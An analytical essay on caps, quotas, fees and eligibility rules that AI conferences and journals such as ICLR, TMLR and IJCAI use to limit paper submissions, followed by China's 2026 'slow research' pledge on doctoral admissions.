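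The dispute at ICSE a decade earlier involved many of the same arguments. The organisers of the 2017 meeting limited authors to three papers because, they said, the number of qualified reviewers wasn't keeping up with submissions. Le Goues, who was on the programme committee and had never submitted more than three papers, looked up the report they cited. In it, the chairs of the 2015 conference estimated that a limit of three would have cut submissions by about 8%, or 34 of 452 papers. A reviewer with 18 papers would have had 1.44 fewer to read, which Le Goues called "basically marginal".

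The cap would not have done much for quality either. In 2015, 220 papers received only the two lowest grades. Even if all 34 papers over the cap had been among them, 186 would have remained. Le Goues also worried about junior collaborators. Most authors had only one submission, so limiting prolific researchers would prevent some of their co-authors from submitting anything.

The 2015 report gave another reason not to hurry. Nine in ten reviewers had found their workload manageable, and the chairs advised their successors to stop panicking about growth. Reviewing workloads at machine learning conferences are not so manageable today. But Le Goues's arithmetic still applies to them, because a cap that affects only a few very prolific authors can't do much to reduce a workload created by everyone else.

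### Whose paper the conference rejects

When an author goes over the limit, the conference has to decide which papers to reject, and most of those papers have other authors who broke no rule. Cao and colleagues describe the usual method, which CVPR used in 2025. The conference goes through papers in the order they arrived and rejects any paper with an author who has already reached the limit.

Suppose a professor submits 26 papers to a conference with a cap of 25. The professor wrote the first 25 alone and the last one with a student who has no other submission. The conference rejects the last paper, so the professor loses one of 26 papers and the student loses their only one. Rejecting any of the other 25 would not have affected the student. The rule also gives people whose co-authors submit many papers a reason to submit early, although a paper's submission date is unrelated to its quality.

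ICLR rejects excess papers at random until every author is within the limit. In the example, the student would lose the paper one time in 26 instead of every time. ICLR also flags the excess when authors register their abstracts, several days before the papers are due, so a group can choose which papers to withdraw. It can't remove the professor's name instead, because ICLR doesn't allow adding or removing authors after the abstract deadline. The students' papers are then safe only if the group agrees to protect them, and the professor probably has the most say in that.

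Ideally, everyone over the limit would keep exactly the permitted number of papers and everyone else would keep all of theirs. Cao and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee this when a conference has three or more authors. For example, if a professor submits 26 papers, each with a different student who has no other submission, bringing the professor within the limit means rejecting at least one student's only paper.

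To limit the harm, Cao and colleagues suggest minimising the average share of papers that each author has rejected by the conference. In the example with one student, rejecting the shared paper means the professor loses 1/26 of their papers and the student loses all of theirs, an average of 52%. Rejecting one of the professor's solo papers instead lowers the average to 2%. Cao and colleagues also considered minimising the loss of the worst-off author, but proved that this problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly.

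Cao and colleagues state that a linear program, a kind of problem that computers solve quickly, always finds the best answer for the average, but this isn't true in general. Suppose each pair among three authors has written one paper together, and the cap is one paper per author. The linear program keeps half of each paper, or one and a half in total. A conference can't review half a paper, and it can keep only one whole paper because any two share an author. Conferences could still use more general software or round the answer, but neither is guaranteed to find the best answer quickly. The method also hasn't been tested realistically, since Cao and colleagues had no data on rejections from conferences with caps and relied on constructed examples.

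Li and colleagues try to enforce a limit while rejecting as few papers as possible. If two professors are each one paper over the limit and have written a paper together, rejecting that paper brings both within it. A conference that instead picks one of each professor's other papers rejects two. Using ICLR's records, they found that better choices could avoid up to 19% of such rejections. That reduction, from 26 rejected papers to 21, came from a hypothetical limit of 22 papers per author at ICLR 2024.

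Rejecting fewer papers can also conflict with protecting students. If the two professors' joint paper is also a student's only submission, Li and colleagues' approach would reject it, while Cao and colleagues' would keep it and reject two of the professors' other papers instead. The choice affects few people when the cap is 20, but it would affect many more students at a cap of ten, which would have removed about a thousand papers from ICLR 2025.

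### TMLR's yearly budget

A flat cap also counts a ten-author paper ten times, once against each author's limit, although the paper needs no more reviewers than a single-author paper. Shah's harmonic quota takes this into account. TMLR adopted a version of it in July 2026.

Each author starts with a submission allowance, and every paper uses part of each of its authors' allowances. The more authors a paper has, the less it uses from each. A paper can be submitted only if all its authors have enough left.

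Shah looked for a rule under which a paper counts less toward each author's limit as the team grows, but not so much less that authors gain by padding the list. The simplest rule, dividing each paper equally among its authors, would let people get around the limit by adding names. A five-author paper would count as a fifth of a paper for each author, so someone with a limit of two could submit two papers alone, or ten by listing four friends on each.

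The answer depends on how much credit people lose when they share a paper. Shah uses a model that Susan Hodge and David Greenberg proposed in 1981 and Nils Hagen later tested against surveys in several fields. It gives the second author half as much credit as the first, the third author a third as much, and so on, and the shares add up to one. If a paper has a authors, the first author's share is 1 ÷ H, where

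H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a.

For five authors, H is about 2.28 and the first author gets 44% of the credit. If the paper also counted as 1 ÷ H of a submission toward each author's limit, adding four names would let the first author submit 2.28 times as many papers but earn only 44% as much credit from each, so their total credit would stay the same. If the paper counted for less than that, the first author would gain by adding names, and if it counted for more, the rule would restrict real collaborations more than necessary.

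Shah then adds a fixed charge that co-authors can't reduce, because even the hundredth name on a paper gains something from being there. Let S be the number of papers an author may submit if they always work alone, and M the number they could never exceed, however many co-authors they had. Everyone starts with a budget of S, and a paper costs each author

S/M + (1 − S/M) ÷ H.

Suppose a journal allows an author two solo papers a year and sets the ceiling at 20. Then S/M is 0.1, and a paper with five authors uses 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ 2.28, or about 0.49, of each author's allowance of 2. Four such papers use 1.98, so an author can submit four in a year but not five.

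Shah proves that under the credit model, a first author can't gain more by padding than by working alone. An author lower on the list can gain at most the credit of one extra paper, and only because authors have to submit whole papers. The rule also discourages two people from adding each other to their papers. If each has written one paper alone, the two papers count as 2 in total toward their limits. If both names are on both papers, each paper counts as 0.7 for each author, and the total rises to 2.8.

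TMLR's *Submission Guidelines and Editorial Policies* set a more generous limit of two papers a year for someone who works alone and nine for someone whose papers all have nine authors. The formula above can't produce those numbers, because even with no ceiling it would allow only five nine-author papers. Shah's generalised rule for such cases drops the fixed charge and shrinks the terms of H more slowly, using 1/2^p, 1/3^p and so on with p below 1. TMLR's numbers give a p of about 0.54, so a five-author paper counts as about 0.32 toward each author's limit.

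The next table shows how many papers one author could submit in a year if every paper had the same number of authors. The figures are calculated from the formulas and rounded down to whole papers.

| Authors per paper | Flat cap of 2 | Shah's example (2 alone, ceiling of 20) | TMLR | Cost split equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
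| 9 | 2 | 4 | 9 | 18 |
| 20 | 2 | 5 | 14 | 40 |

Most authors will have a mixture. A student could submit one paper alone and three with four co-authors, which together cost about 1.96.

TMLR's generous rule weakens the protection against padding author lists, as Shah warns any rule with p below 1 does. A first author who submits two papers alone earns full credit for both. With eight invented collaborators on every paper, the same person could submit nine and earn 35% of the credit for each, or about 3.2 papers' worth in total. The total would be 6.4 under an equal split, but only 1.4 under the stricter rule in Shah's example.

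All these figures assume that each author gets less credit as the list of authors grows. Employers who count papers usually give every co-author credit for a whole one, so any rule that counts shared papers less against each author's limit rewards padding the author list. Suppose nine researchers each submit two single-author papers a year to TMLR. The journal receives 18 papers, and each researcher adds two to their CV. If they put all nine names on every paper, they can submit only nine in total, but each researcher adds nine to their CV. Reviewers have half as many papers to review, but paper counts become an even worse guide to who did the work. Padding would break TMLR's rules, which require every author to have made a substantial intellectual contribution, but an editor can't easily tell who has.

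A flat cap gives authors no reason to add names to a paper, but it tempts them to leave out someone who helped and has already reached the cap. Under either kind of limit, a student can't submit a joint paper with a supervisor who has used up their allowance. This is less likely under TMLR's version, which lets a supervisor sign six five-author papers a year instead of two, but a supervisor with ten students could still reach the limit.

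TMLR doubles the budget of its reviewers and action editors, so a supervisor who reviews could sign 12 such papers. This also gives people a reason to review. Shah had suggested a higher quota for reviewers, and returning part of an author's budget when a paper is accepted. Returning budget would favour people who write good papers, but also people who get lucky.

Rejected papers count against an author's quota at TMLR, even if an editor turns them away without review. An author who revises a rejected paper has to enter it as a new submission, so a second attempt presumably uses as much of the quota as the first. This gives authors some reason to wait until a paper is ready instead of submitting a weak one on the off chance that it is accepted. The journal threatens severe penalties, including lifetime bans, for people who open several accounts to get around the quota.

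TMLR's quota doesn't make authors write less, and those who reach it can still submit to conferences, most of which have much higher limits or none. Even at TMLR, the quota may take a while to have an effect, because someone who writes with four colleagues can submit six papers before reaching it. It should work fastest against people who submit many papers at once, especially those who work alone with an AI agent and can therefore submit only two.

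### Paying to submit

A fee lets people submit as many papers as they are willing to pay for. For its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI, IJCAI charged $100 per submission but waived the fee if none of the paper's authors appeared on any other submission. In its *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), IJCAI says the fee is meant to encourage quality over quantity and promises to spend all the proceeds on reviewers.

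The waiver makes splitting a paper more expensive. A lone author who submits one paper pays nothing. If they split it into two, neither paper qualifies for the waiver, and they owe $200. Splitting it into three costs $300.

The fee also affects people with only one paper if a co-author submits several. A supervisor who submits one paper with each of five students would face a bill of $500. A well-funded group could easily pay this, but in a poorer one the students might have to pay it themselves or leave the supervisor off. *The Price of Peer Review?* (Zachariah, 2025) begins its list of concerns with the flat rate, which is the same for every author regardless of country or income. IJCAI could charge less in poorer countries, or charge only for an author's third paper and beyond, but either change would raise less money for reviewers.

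IJCAI's *PPI Reviewer Benefits* explains how reviewers receive the money. Those who finish every stage on time and take on extra papers get free conference registration. Reliable reviewers who do less get half off, and people who help with one or two emergency reviews get a quarter off. IJCAI keeps whatever is left for the next year's reviewers. These rewards are only useful to reviewers who attend, so those who can't afford the trip get nothing.

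Submissions to IJCAI grew far less in 2026 than those to AAAI and ICML, which both more than doubled. The German Informatics Society's *Daily Reporting from the Conference* (2026) gives a total of 6,342 submissions across several tracks, of which IJCAI accepted 858, or 13.5%. myhuiban's *Conference Information*, an unofficial listing, gives 5,651 submissions for 2024 and 5,404 for 2025. That would make the 2026 increase about 17%, though it may have been smaller if the earlier totals cover fewer tracks. At the opening ceremony, the programme chair, Diego Calvanese, partly credited the fee with keeping numbers down.

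This is the most encouraging result for any of these limits, but it comes from one conference in one year. IJCAI had been growing slowly, or not at all, before it charged anything, and the China Computer Federation had lowered IJCAI's ranking. Authors could also have avoided the fee by submitting to ICML, which was free and had a deadline close to IJCAI's in late January. If they did, the fee moved some of the reviewing work from IJCAI to ICML. The effect might be smaller if every conference charged, because authors couldn't avoid the fee by switching.

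Whether a submission fee deters an author depends on how much an acceptance is worth to them. If a paper has a 26% chance of acceptance, paying $100 makes sense when acceptance is worth more than about $385. If the chance is 5%, acceptance has to be worth more than $2,000. A student whose first job depends on one more paper may well pay even then, but someone who submits 20 such papers in the hope that one gets through would need $2,000 up front.

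In *AI-generated conference submissions*, Tiwari (2026) suggested to a mailing list of programming language researchers that IJCAI's fee would also keep out papers written entirely by AI. The fee should discourage someone from submitting dozens of these papers under their own name, but it would not stop them from writing one for each of a dozen acquaintances, since each would qualify for the waiver.

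## ICLR 2027's limit on new authors and the supply of researchers

IJCAI's fee and ICLR's cap of 20 papers apply to newcomers and professors alike. For 2027, ICLR also set a much lower limit for teams in which nobody has published at a major venue. Its organisers argue that a field with many more newcomers than experts may not have enough people to review every submission.

### Who counts as new

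Under ICLR's author guidelines, each author may appear on at most one paper "in which no author is an eligible reciprocal reviewer". To be eligible, a researcher needs one accepted paper at any of 25 listed conferences and journals in machine learning, language, vision, robotics and general AI. The organisers' blog post describes the rule as a limit of one paper for people who have never published at a major conference. This is misleading, because someone who has never published can appear on 20 submissions if each has an eligible co-author.

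The rule gives unpublished teams a reason to shorten their author lists. Suppose four students who have never published worked together on four papers. If they put all their names on every paper, they can submit only one. If they list a different student on each, they can submit all four, though the author lists would be false.

People with long records in other fields can also count as new. The list leaves out the *Annals of Statistics*, although NeurIPS presents some of that journal's papers at its meeting. A statistician who has published there for 20 years may submit only one paper without an eligible co-author, whereas one paper at a listed robotics conference is enough to let a student submit 20. The list is broader than the previous year's, which included only the three major conferences and equivalent journals. Teams without a qualified author didn't have to review that year and faced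 no special limit.

CVPR adopted almost the same rule for 2027, but its list of venues includes computer graphics and leaves out the language conferences and TMLR. A researcher with ten ACL papers and none elsewhere therefore counts as new at CVPR but not at ICLR. CVPR checks only the publications in an author's OpenReview profile, so experienced researchers who forget to import theirs also count as new.

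### Papers without a reviewer

About 20% of submissions to ICLR 2026 had no author on the programme committee, according to ICLR's organisers. About 15% of these papers had a single author, and about 40% had an author with several such papers. ICLR desk-rejected a quarter of the papers without an author on the committee and accepted the rest about half as often as papers with one.

Given ICLR's overall acceptance rate of 27.4%, these figures imply rates of roughly 31% for supported papers and 16% for unsupported papers that reached reviewers. At that rate, about 460 unsupported papers would have been accepted, or one in twelve of all accepted papers. The organisers acknowledge that many of the unsupported papers were excellent.

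The 20% figure probably overstates how many papers would have fallen under the new rule. The organisers compared author lists with the final committee, so they also counted papers whose authors were eligible but did not review. The desk rejection figures are also hard to reconcile, since a quarter of the unsupported papers would be about 980, but ICLR's retrospective reports only 779 desk rejections for the whole conference. The larger number may include papers that ICLR removed before it counted valid submissions.

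The organisers admit that the rule will hurt some good researchers, including people from other fields and junior authors whose good papers have piled up because of poor reviews. Luck matters a lot for these junior authors, because inconsistent reviewing leaves some students with three good papers and no acceptances. Without an eligible co-author, such a student can now submit only one paper to ICLR, while an equally good student who had one paper accepted can submit 20.

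The rule also encourages gift authorship, in which a paper lists someone who did not contribute to it. A newcomer with three papers can submit them all by adding an eligible researcher as an author on two of them. The newcomer gets two more chances at acceptance and the researcher may get two more publications, so neither has a reason to report the other. ICLR says it is monitoring for such deals and asks people to report any they learn of.

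Even an honest co-author may do little to relieve the shortage of reviewers. If a professor submits one paper with each of 20 students, the papers need about 60 reviews at three each, but ICLR requires only six from the professor. ICLR also allows 20 students to each submit a paper alone, in which case the papers need the same number of reviews and the students don't have to write any.

### What the rule would save

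Arbuzov and colleagues added authors to their model of noisy reviewing to test limits like ICLR's. In the simulation, 30,000 authors lead about 20,000 papers a round, and newcomers increase the number of authors by 40% each round. An author's ability partly predicts the quality of the papers they lead. After one round without limits, the researchers applied each limit for three rounds and reported the results of the third.

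ICLR's rule has been compared with two stricter limits. The first, the strict rule, allows a paper only if at least one author has had a paper accepted before. Under the second, the self-limit, each lead author submits only the two papers they consider their best.

| Limit | Papers blocked | Reviewing hours saved | Top 3% of papers accepted | Blocked papers led by newcomers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
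| None | 0% | 0% | 91% | – |
| ICLR's rule | 3.6% | about 4% | 89% | 76% |
| Strict rule | 10% | 10% | 84% | 68% |
| Self-limit of two | 24% | 24% | 89% | 29% |

Newcomers, people who joined in the latest round, make up 29% of authors but lead 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule blocks. The rule saves very little work. At NeurIPS 2026, a 3.6% saving would have been about 6,600 of an estimated 184,000 hours. The self-limit saves far more and doesn't single out newcomers, but it relies on authors to judge their own papers better than a reviewer would.

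ICLR's figures suggest a similar reduction. If the papers by authors with several unsupported submissions came in pairs and ICLR kept one from each pair, it would reject 4% of all submissions (0.20 × 0.40 ÷ 2). The organisers expected the unsupported share to be much higher for 2027. If it doubled and the other figures stayed the same, the rule would remove 8%. That would help, but submissions probably more than doubled in the same year.

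Limiting each newcomer to one paper may achieve little, judging by figures from the language conferences. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL sustainable reviewing policy* (2026) reports that 38% of about 17,000 submissions in May came from authors with no available publication record. Most of these authors submitted only one paper, so ICLR's rule would not have affected them.

### Whether newcomers' papers are as good

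Arbuzov and colleagues assume that newcomers are as able as everyone else, and their simulated reviewers are so inconsistent that a past acceptance is weak evidence of an author's ability. After three rounds, authors with an acceptance are only about a tenth of a standard deviation more able than the rest. The papers that ICLR's rule blocks are therefore about as good, on average, as those it lets through.

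ICLR's acceptance data don't fit this. In the researchers' model of reviewing, the average of three review scores has a standard deviation √(1 + 2.45/3) times that of paper quality, or about 1.35 times. Acceptance rates of 31% and 16% correspond to thresholds 0.52 standard deviations apart on a bell curve. If both groups of papers vary equally in quality, the unsupported papers must be worse on average by 0.52 × 1.35, or about 0.7 standard deviations of paper quality. By comparison, the papers that authors drop under the self-limit are about 0.45 standard deviations worse than those they submit.

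This gap is between papers, so it doesn't show that newcomers are less able. A first-year student whose supervisor co-authors the paper is also a newcomer, but that paper counts as supported. Unsupported authors may do worse because they have no experienced colleague to catch mistakes or explain what reviewers expect. The organisers say some of these authors' papers were clearly low-quality or AI-generated. Reviewers may also favour established groups if they have seen the preprint and know who wrote it.

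If blocked papers are weaker than average, ICLR's rule keeps out fewer good papers than the simulation suggests. It wouldn't save more reviewing time, though, because a weak paper takes as many reviews as a strong one unless the conference desk-rejects it.

The organisers' figures also don't separate authors with one unsupported paper from those with several, and the rule restricts only the second group. Someone with four such papers might be a productive physicist or might have had a coding agent produce them with little supervision. ICLR publishes all submissions with their authors' names after its decisions, so outsiders will be able to compare authors who submitted one such paper with those who submitted several.

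### Vouching for a paper, or explaining it

ACL Rolling Review considered giving every newcomer one free submission, as ICLR does, but decided it lacked the reviewing capacity. Its rule requires a qualified volunteer to vouch for each paper, and papers without one enter a lottery for the remaining capacity. A volunteer can vouch for at most two submissions and may have to write up to ten reviews. At three reviews per paper, two submissions need six reviews, so a volunteer who writes ten also provides enough for one paper from the lottery.

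The supporter does not have to be an author, so a newcomer can get help without adding a co-author. But newcomers have to find someone willing, and ACL Rolling Review threatens to penalise or ban people who repeatedly endorse poor work, so researchers have little reason to endorse a stranger. To make entry easier, the organisers have broadened the qualifications for reviewers. They also propose to match newcomers with mentors and to let people with equivalent experience apply to review.

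In theoretical computer science, STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes a limit of five papers per author, regardless of their record. The organisers worry that people can now use AI to solve open problems they don't understand, then fail to answer basic questions about the work at the conference. They will therefore publish all submissions with the authors' names and require a video for each. A video tests authors' understanding of their work more directly than their publication record does, and newcomers can pass this test without knowing anyone. However, an author could read out a script written by AI, and somebody has to watch the videos.

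### Reviewing in stages

Arbuzov and colleagues propose letting everyone submit but changing how conferences judge papers. An AI system would first check that each paper is clearly written and basically sound, and reject the worst fifth. It would also draft a short summary, or "gist", of the problem, idea, claimed result and evidence, which the authors would correct. A conference that doesn't want AI to reject papers could skip the first check.

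Each submission lists one of its authors as a reader, who needs no publication record. Readers receive ten gists at a time and rank them, which should take about an hour. After twenty readers have ranked each gist, the top 30% of submissions get three full reviews. The reviewers check whether the paper supports the claims in its gist, and the conference combines their scores with the rankings to decide which papers to accept.

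Ranking takes 1.6 hours per submission (80% of papers × 20 readers × 6 minutes), and full reviews take 1.8 (30% × 3 reviews × 2 hours). The simulated results are much better than those of current reviewing:

| | Current review | Staged review |
|---|---|---|
| Expert hours per submission | 6.0 | 3.4 |
| Chance of acceptance, top 3–10% | 74% | 95.5% |
| Chance of acceptance, 10–25% | 51% | 68.5% |
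| Chance of acceptance, 25–50% | 26% | 18% |
| Chance of acceptance, bottom half | 5% | 0.3% |
| Accepted papers that a second run would keep | 50% | 73% |

The drawback is that seven in ten papers would get no written review from a person. Authors whose papers failed the first check would receive the AI's report, and those whose papers failed at the ranking stage would also learn roughly where readers had ranked them. Newcomers without experienced colleagues would probably miss the reviews most. A conference could give each of these papers one two-hour review, which would add 1.4 hours per submission and bring the total to 4.8 hours, still less than the current six.

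These gains depend on how well people can judge a paper from its gist. The researchers have no measurements of this and assume that ranking a gist is as accurate as a full review. When they tested worse cases, they found that a paper in the top 3 to 10% would still be accepted 86% of the time if the rankings were three times as noisy. If readers' rankings and full reviews were both six times as noisy, that paper's chance would fall to 74%, the same as today.

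Astronomy provides some evidence that ranking can work. Applicants for time on the ALMA telescope rank one another's proposals in sets of ten, and across more than 8,000 proposals their rankings followed the same broad trends as those of expert panels. But a telescope proposal describes work not yet done, while a finished paper reports results, and its gist can make a false result sound impressive. The full reviews should catch such papers among the finalists, but by then those papers may have displaced better ones.

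Readers could also cheat by ranking competing papers low, or have a chatbot do the ranking. The researchers suggest comparing each reader's ranking with the consensus, though a chatbot's ranking might be close to the consensus. They also warn that quick judgements of short summaries may favour conventional work that is easy to summarise.

Staged review would discourage weak submissions but still reward writing more good papers. Two papers from the 10 to 25% band would get an expected 1.37 acceptances, compared with 0.955 for one from the top 3 to 10%, so a student choosing between them would still do better with two, as under current reviewing.

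### Training fewer researchers

ICLR's organisers expect that a field of roughly constant size would eventually have enough qualified reviewers for every paper. Slower growth would lower the share of newcomers. If the number of authors grows by 40% a year and nobody leaves, newcomers make up 29% of the total (0.4 ÷ 1.4). At 10% growth, they make up 9%.

Universities could slow growth by admitting fewer doctoral students. This would partly reverse the expansion of research groups that Cho describes. Fewer people would also compete for the same jobs several years later.

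It would do much less to reduce the number of unsupported papers. Most doctoral students have a supervisor who can review, so having fewer students would mainly reduce the number of supported papers and, after a few years, the number of reviewers. A university that acted alone would also lose students to its rivals without noticeably slowing the field.

Fewer PhD places could even increase the pressure to publish before a PhD. Suppose admissions committees favour applicants with the most papers. If universities cut the number of places from 100 to 50, applicants ranked 51st to 100th would need more papers to get in. To avoid this, universities would have to stop counting papers when they choose students, or discourage people from applying.

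Some senior researchers already discourage newcomers. Hany Farid, who teaches at the University of California, Berkeley, advises students against entering the field, according to Futurism. But the students most likely to take this advice may be those who want to work slowly and carefully. If they stay out while people who enjoy competing to publish quickly still enter, the field will have fewer researchers but may produce more papers per person.

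Farid also pointed to Kevin Zhu, a recent Berkeley graduate who claimed to have published 113 AI papers in 2025. "I can't carefully read 100 technical papers a year," Farid wrote. Someone who spent 2,000 hours that year working only on those papers would have had about 18 hours for each.

Many of Zhu's co-authors had taken part in Algoverse, a research programme that Zhu started for high school and college students. Students pay $3,325 each for a 12-week online course and are expected to submit work to AI conferences. Students on courses like this compete to publish before they have applied for a PhD, and a published paper may help them get into a programme.

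The number of papers doesn't show how good they are or how much the students learned. Paid courses can give students who know no researchers the same guidance that a pupil with a parent in a university laboratory may get for free. But many families can't afford $3,325, and students who are expected to submit a paper after 12 weeks have little time to try another idea if the first one fails.

ICLR's limits would not stop such a programme. One mentor with a paper at a listed venue could submit 20 papers, each with a different student, and a company could submit more by hiring more mentors. An independent student with two good papers and no mentor could submit only one of them.

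### The case for open entry

Newcomers sometimes do important work that nobody recognises at first. ACL gives Test-of-Time awards to papers from 10 and 25 years earlier that have had a major impact. Reiter notes that a master's student published one of the 2026 winners in a student workshop, and that none of the winners received a best paper award when they were new. A single example can't show how often this happens, and ICLR's rule would still let a student submit one such paper. The example is better evidence against the strict rule, under which a student without an established co-author could submit nothing.

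The field also needs newcomers to become reviewers, and at ICLR they qualify by getting a paper accepted. If a newcomer's paper has a 16% chance of acceptance at each of the three major conferences and the decisions are independent, submitting one paper to each gives the newcomer a 41% chance of qualifying within a year, and submitting two to each raises it to 65%. If NeurIPS and ICML copied ICLR's limit, some capable people would have to wait longer before they could review.

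## The Chinese slow research pledge of October 2026

ICLR's limits restrict what newcomers may submit, but they don't remove the reason newcomers want so many papers. In October 2026, Han Xiaoguang, an associate professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen, and more than 100 other teachers in computing and AI tried to remove it. They called on faculty to stop judging graduate applicants by their number of papers and promised to stop doing so themselves. Some students welcomed the pledge, but many were angry, partly because the signatories publish so much.

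### Three applicants in September

Han became worried in September, when many undergraduates in China ask to join research groups. 侯 (2026), in the China Science Daily article *一份“慢科研”倡议和一群慢不下来的本科生*, describes three of Han's applicants. One had just started the third year of university and had already submitted a paper to ICLR as first author. Han asked what question the paper addressed, why it mattered, where earlier work fell short and what was new. The student could not answer clearly. A doctoral student had supplied the idea, and the undergraduate had finished the experiments within two months. When Han asked about the hurry, the student said that classmates had already submitted many papers, and mentioned hearing that a doctoral place in Hong Kong requires three papers in "class A", the top grade in the China Computer Federation's ranking of conferences and journals.

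Another applicant had only rejections, and said without being asked that students with publications didn't understand research much better. The third had several papers but did poorly in a technical discussion. Han took both into the group, where the unpublished student did well and the published one was average. Three students are too few to show how often a publication list misleads, but within a month Han had seen such lists both understate and overstate a student's ability.

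The rumour about three papers is older than the recent surge. As a student, Xue Tianfan, a signatory who is now an assistant professor at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, heard the same number quoted for a leading North American university. Xue adopted it as a target, and learned only later that the supervisor had no such threshold and cared more about whether an applicant's research matched the supervisor's interests. A rumour like this can survive even if no supervisor uses such a threshold, because applicants see that many successful applicants' CVs list papers, but they don't see why the supervisor chose those people.

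Some undergraduates do publish at this level. According to *从本科开始卷AI顶会论文？* (2026), an article on the Chinese site NetEase, CVPR accepted ten papers that year from one university's AI laboratory, seven of them with an undergraduate as first author. A student about to start the fourth year asked one signatory to "arrange" a first-author paper within six months, in time for applications.

### What the signatories promised

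Han and the others published their statement on 16 October and addressed it to all undergraduates who hope to do research. The public list has 120 names. The signatories state that the number of papers is not their core criterion for selecting doctoral students. 张 (2026), in *创新谈丨让想做“慢科研”的人能慢下来*, a commentary in Science and Technology Daily, describes two commitments:

- When they admit doctoral students, the signatories will not screen them by number of papers. They will look mainly at how deeply applicants understand their work, how well they think and what potential they have for research.
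- In their own laboratories, they will put teaching students to think independently ahead of producing papers.

The signatories don't ask undergraduates to stay out of laboratories. One of them, Xiu Yuliang, an assistant professor at Westlake University, wants students to carry out a complete research project before they apply for a doctorate, and considers it secondary whether the project leads to a paper. Han says "deep research" would be a better name than "slow research". By this he means reading the literature, forming a hypothesis, designing experiments and analysing the results, rather than running experiments for someone else's idea.

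The commitment on admissions covers only doctoral applicants, although Han wanted teachers to drop paper counts in graduate admissions generally. It does not change how many papers universities require for a master's degree or doctorate, or how many teachers need to keep their jobs. Signatories told NetEase (网易) that they had no power over those rules, so they promised only what they could decide themselves.

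Outsiders would have trouble checking either commitment. A supervisor who prefers applicants with papers can honestly describe this as a preference for research experience, since students with more experience tend to have more papers.

### Admission without the entrance examination

Most Chinese students who want to do a postgraduate degree at home take a national entrance examination. Universities can exempt some of their strongest undergraduates by recommending them, which is called *baoyan*. Recommended students still have to find a university that will admit them. Departments invite candidates to summer camps at the end of the third year, and students mainly settle their places in August and September, before the fourth year has properly begun.

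Papers can help at both stages. Huang Yating, an associate professor of education at Zhejiang University, says many universities have explicit criteria for deciding whom to recommend, including papers, grades, competitions and research projects. Supervisors elsewhere then see the papers on the student's CV. Grades are hard to improve late in a degree, so students who want to stand out turn to research and competitions.

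Students have little time to publish a paper. Huang notes that a project often takes most of a year from the first reading to an accepted paper, and students need a competitive application before the summer camps start. On the conferences' current calendars, a third-year student who submits to ICLR in September should get a decision in December, and one who submits to ICML in January around the end of April. NeurIPS takes papers in May and decides after the camps are over. A student who wants a chance at both ICLR and ICML therefore has to finish a paper by the start of the third year and start work on it during the second.

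The second try is valuable because reviewing is so inconsistent. By Arbuzov and colleagues' estimates, it raises a good paper's chance of acceptance from about a half to three quarters. Someone who starts a few months late loses the second try, however good the paper is.

Cheng Zhenfei (a pseudonym), a student whom 侯 interviewed, planned for this route from his first year. He attended one of the less prestigious universities in a former government programme for leading institutions. He ranked in the top five in his subject, but learned from older students that grades from his university would not be enough. In his second year he spent three months learning about AI, then looked for a teacher who had already helped students publish class A papers. He told the teacher he wanted a first-author paper for his application. He had no particular research interest, and calls his motives at the time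 "purely utilitarian".

Cheng wrote two more papers as an intern at another university. After submitting them, he felt ready to contact supervisors and sent more than 300 letters in March. By the time he applied, he had one first-author paper accepted at a class A conference and two others under review. From May to July he worked online for six research groups at five leading universities at the same time. He got a place at the University of Science and Technology of China.

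The two papers under review presumably helped. If supervisors give any credit for papers under review, students have a reason to submit weak ones even when they expect a rejection, as long as it arrives after the interviews.

### "Welding the door shut"

Many people praised the pledge at first. Then students recognised teachers who had rejected them among the signatories, and began to look up how much the signatories published. The publication 甲子光年, quoted by 网易, identified 119 of the 120 signatories in publication records. They were named on an average of 27 papers each in 2025, with a median of 21. For someone who works 2,000 hours a year, 27 papers is one every 74 hours or so.

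Students accused the signatories of boarding the bus and then "welding the door shut". One widely liked comment joked that undergraduates in the signatories' own groups did the fastest research. Others published a "fast research" pledge in reply, arguing that students have to work fast as long as the rules reward speed. They wanted the signatories to write slower research into those rules instead of recommending it to people who had no power to change them.

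The rejections are poor evidence that signatories had been selecting applicants by how many papers they had. A supervisor with 200 applicants and two places rejects 99% of them under any criterion. One angry comment complained that the teachers on the list turned away applicants who did have papers, as one would expect if papers didn't decide admission.

The signatories' publication records are more damaging. When a group publishes 27 papers a year, the commitment about laboratories is harder to believe, because students who join can reasonably expect pressure to produce, however they were admitted. The number doesn't contradict the commitment on admissions, since a teacher can run such a group and still choose students for their understanding. Some signatories conceded part of this criticism to 网易, saying they can't fully control how much their groups publish because their own students are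 anxious to publish too.

Students from less famous universities have a further objection, because a paper may be the only thing on their CV that a distant supervisor will notice. Cheng's papers got him into a much better university than his grades alone probably would have. He would have been worse off if supervisors had ignored papers and relied on the name of an applicant's university. One signatory sympathised with such students, who have only their papers to win them recognition. Another, who admits doctoral students, opposed judging applicants by papers alone but conceded that a uniform measure of research ability would be hard to find.

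Han and some other signatories think teachers and students are working to different timetables. Many of the teachers learned to do research over years of false starts, before AI tools developed so quickly, and they believe this slow beginning made them faster later. Students have to show results before the summer camps. Huang says their early planning is a rational response to competition and has become "a survival strategy". The number of competitors has also been growing. Chinese universities planned to admit 435,000 computing undergraduates in 2024, over 40,000 more than the year before. The total fell by 1.1% in 2026, but that year's entrants won't apply for postgraduate places for several years.

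The teachers think students have misjudged what supervisors want. Han says he has turned down applicants with three or four papers, and that one paper is plenty if the student did the main work. Xue sees little difference between two papers and four, and looks for one good research experience, published or not. In Xue's view, a few papers used to show that a student had reached a certain level, but AI now lets people publish without understanding the subject well, and both universities and companies have noticed. Xue therefore sees the pledge less as a new policy than as an announcement of how people already choose applicants.

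One of the critics' own cases supports this. A student whom 侯 calls Qin Li wrote to signatories, got few replies and lost faith in the pledge. Qin still won a place at Zhejiang University without any papers, on the strength of a competition project and an attempt to use a new network design. But supervisors' preferences at interview matter only to applicants who get one, and students can't know how many other applications went unread because they listed no papers.

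Han had mixed feelings about the response. He stopped adding names to the list because he wanted to protect people from the criticism, but other teachers kept signing in support on a website.

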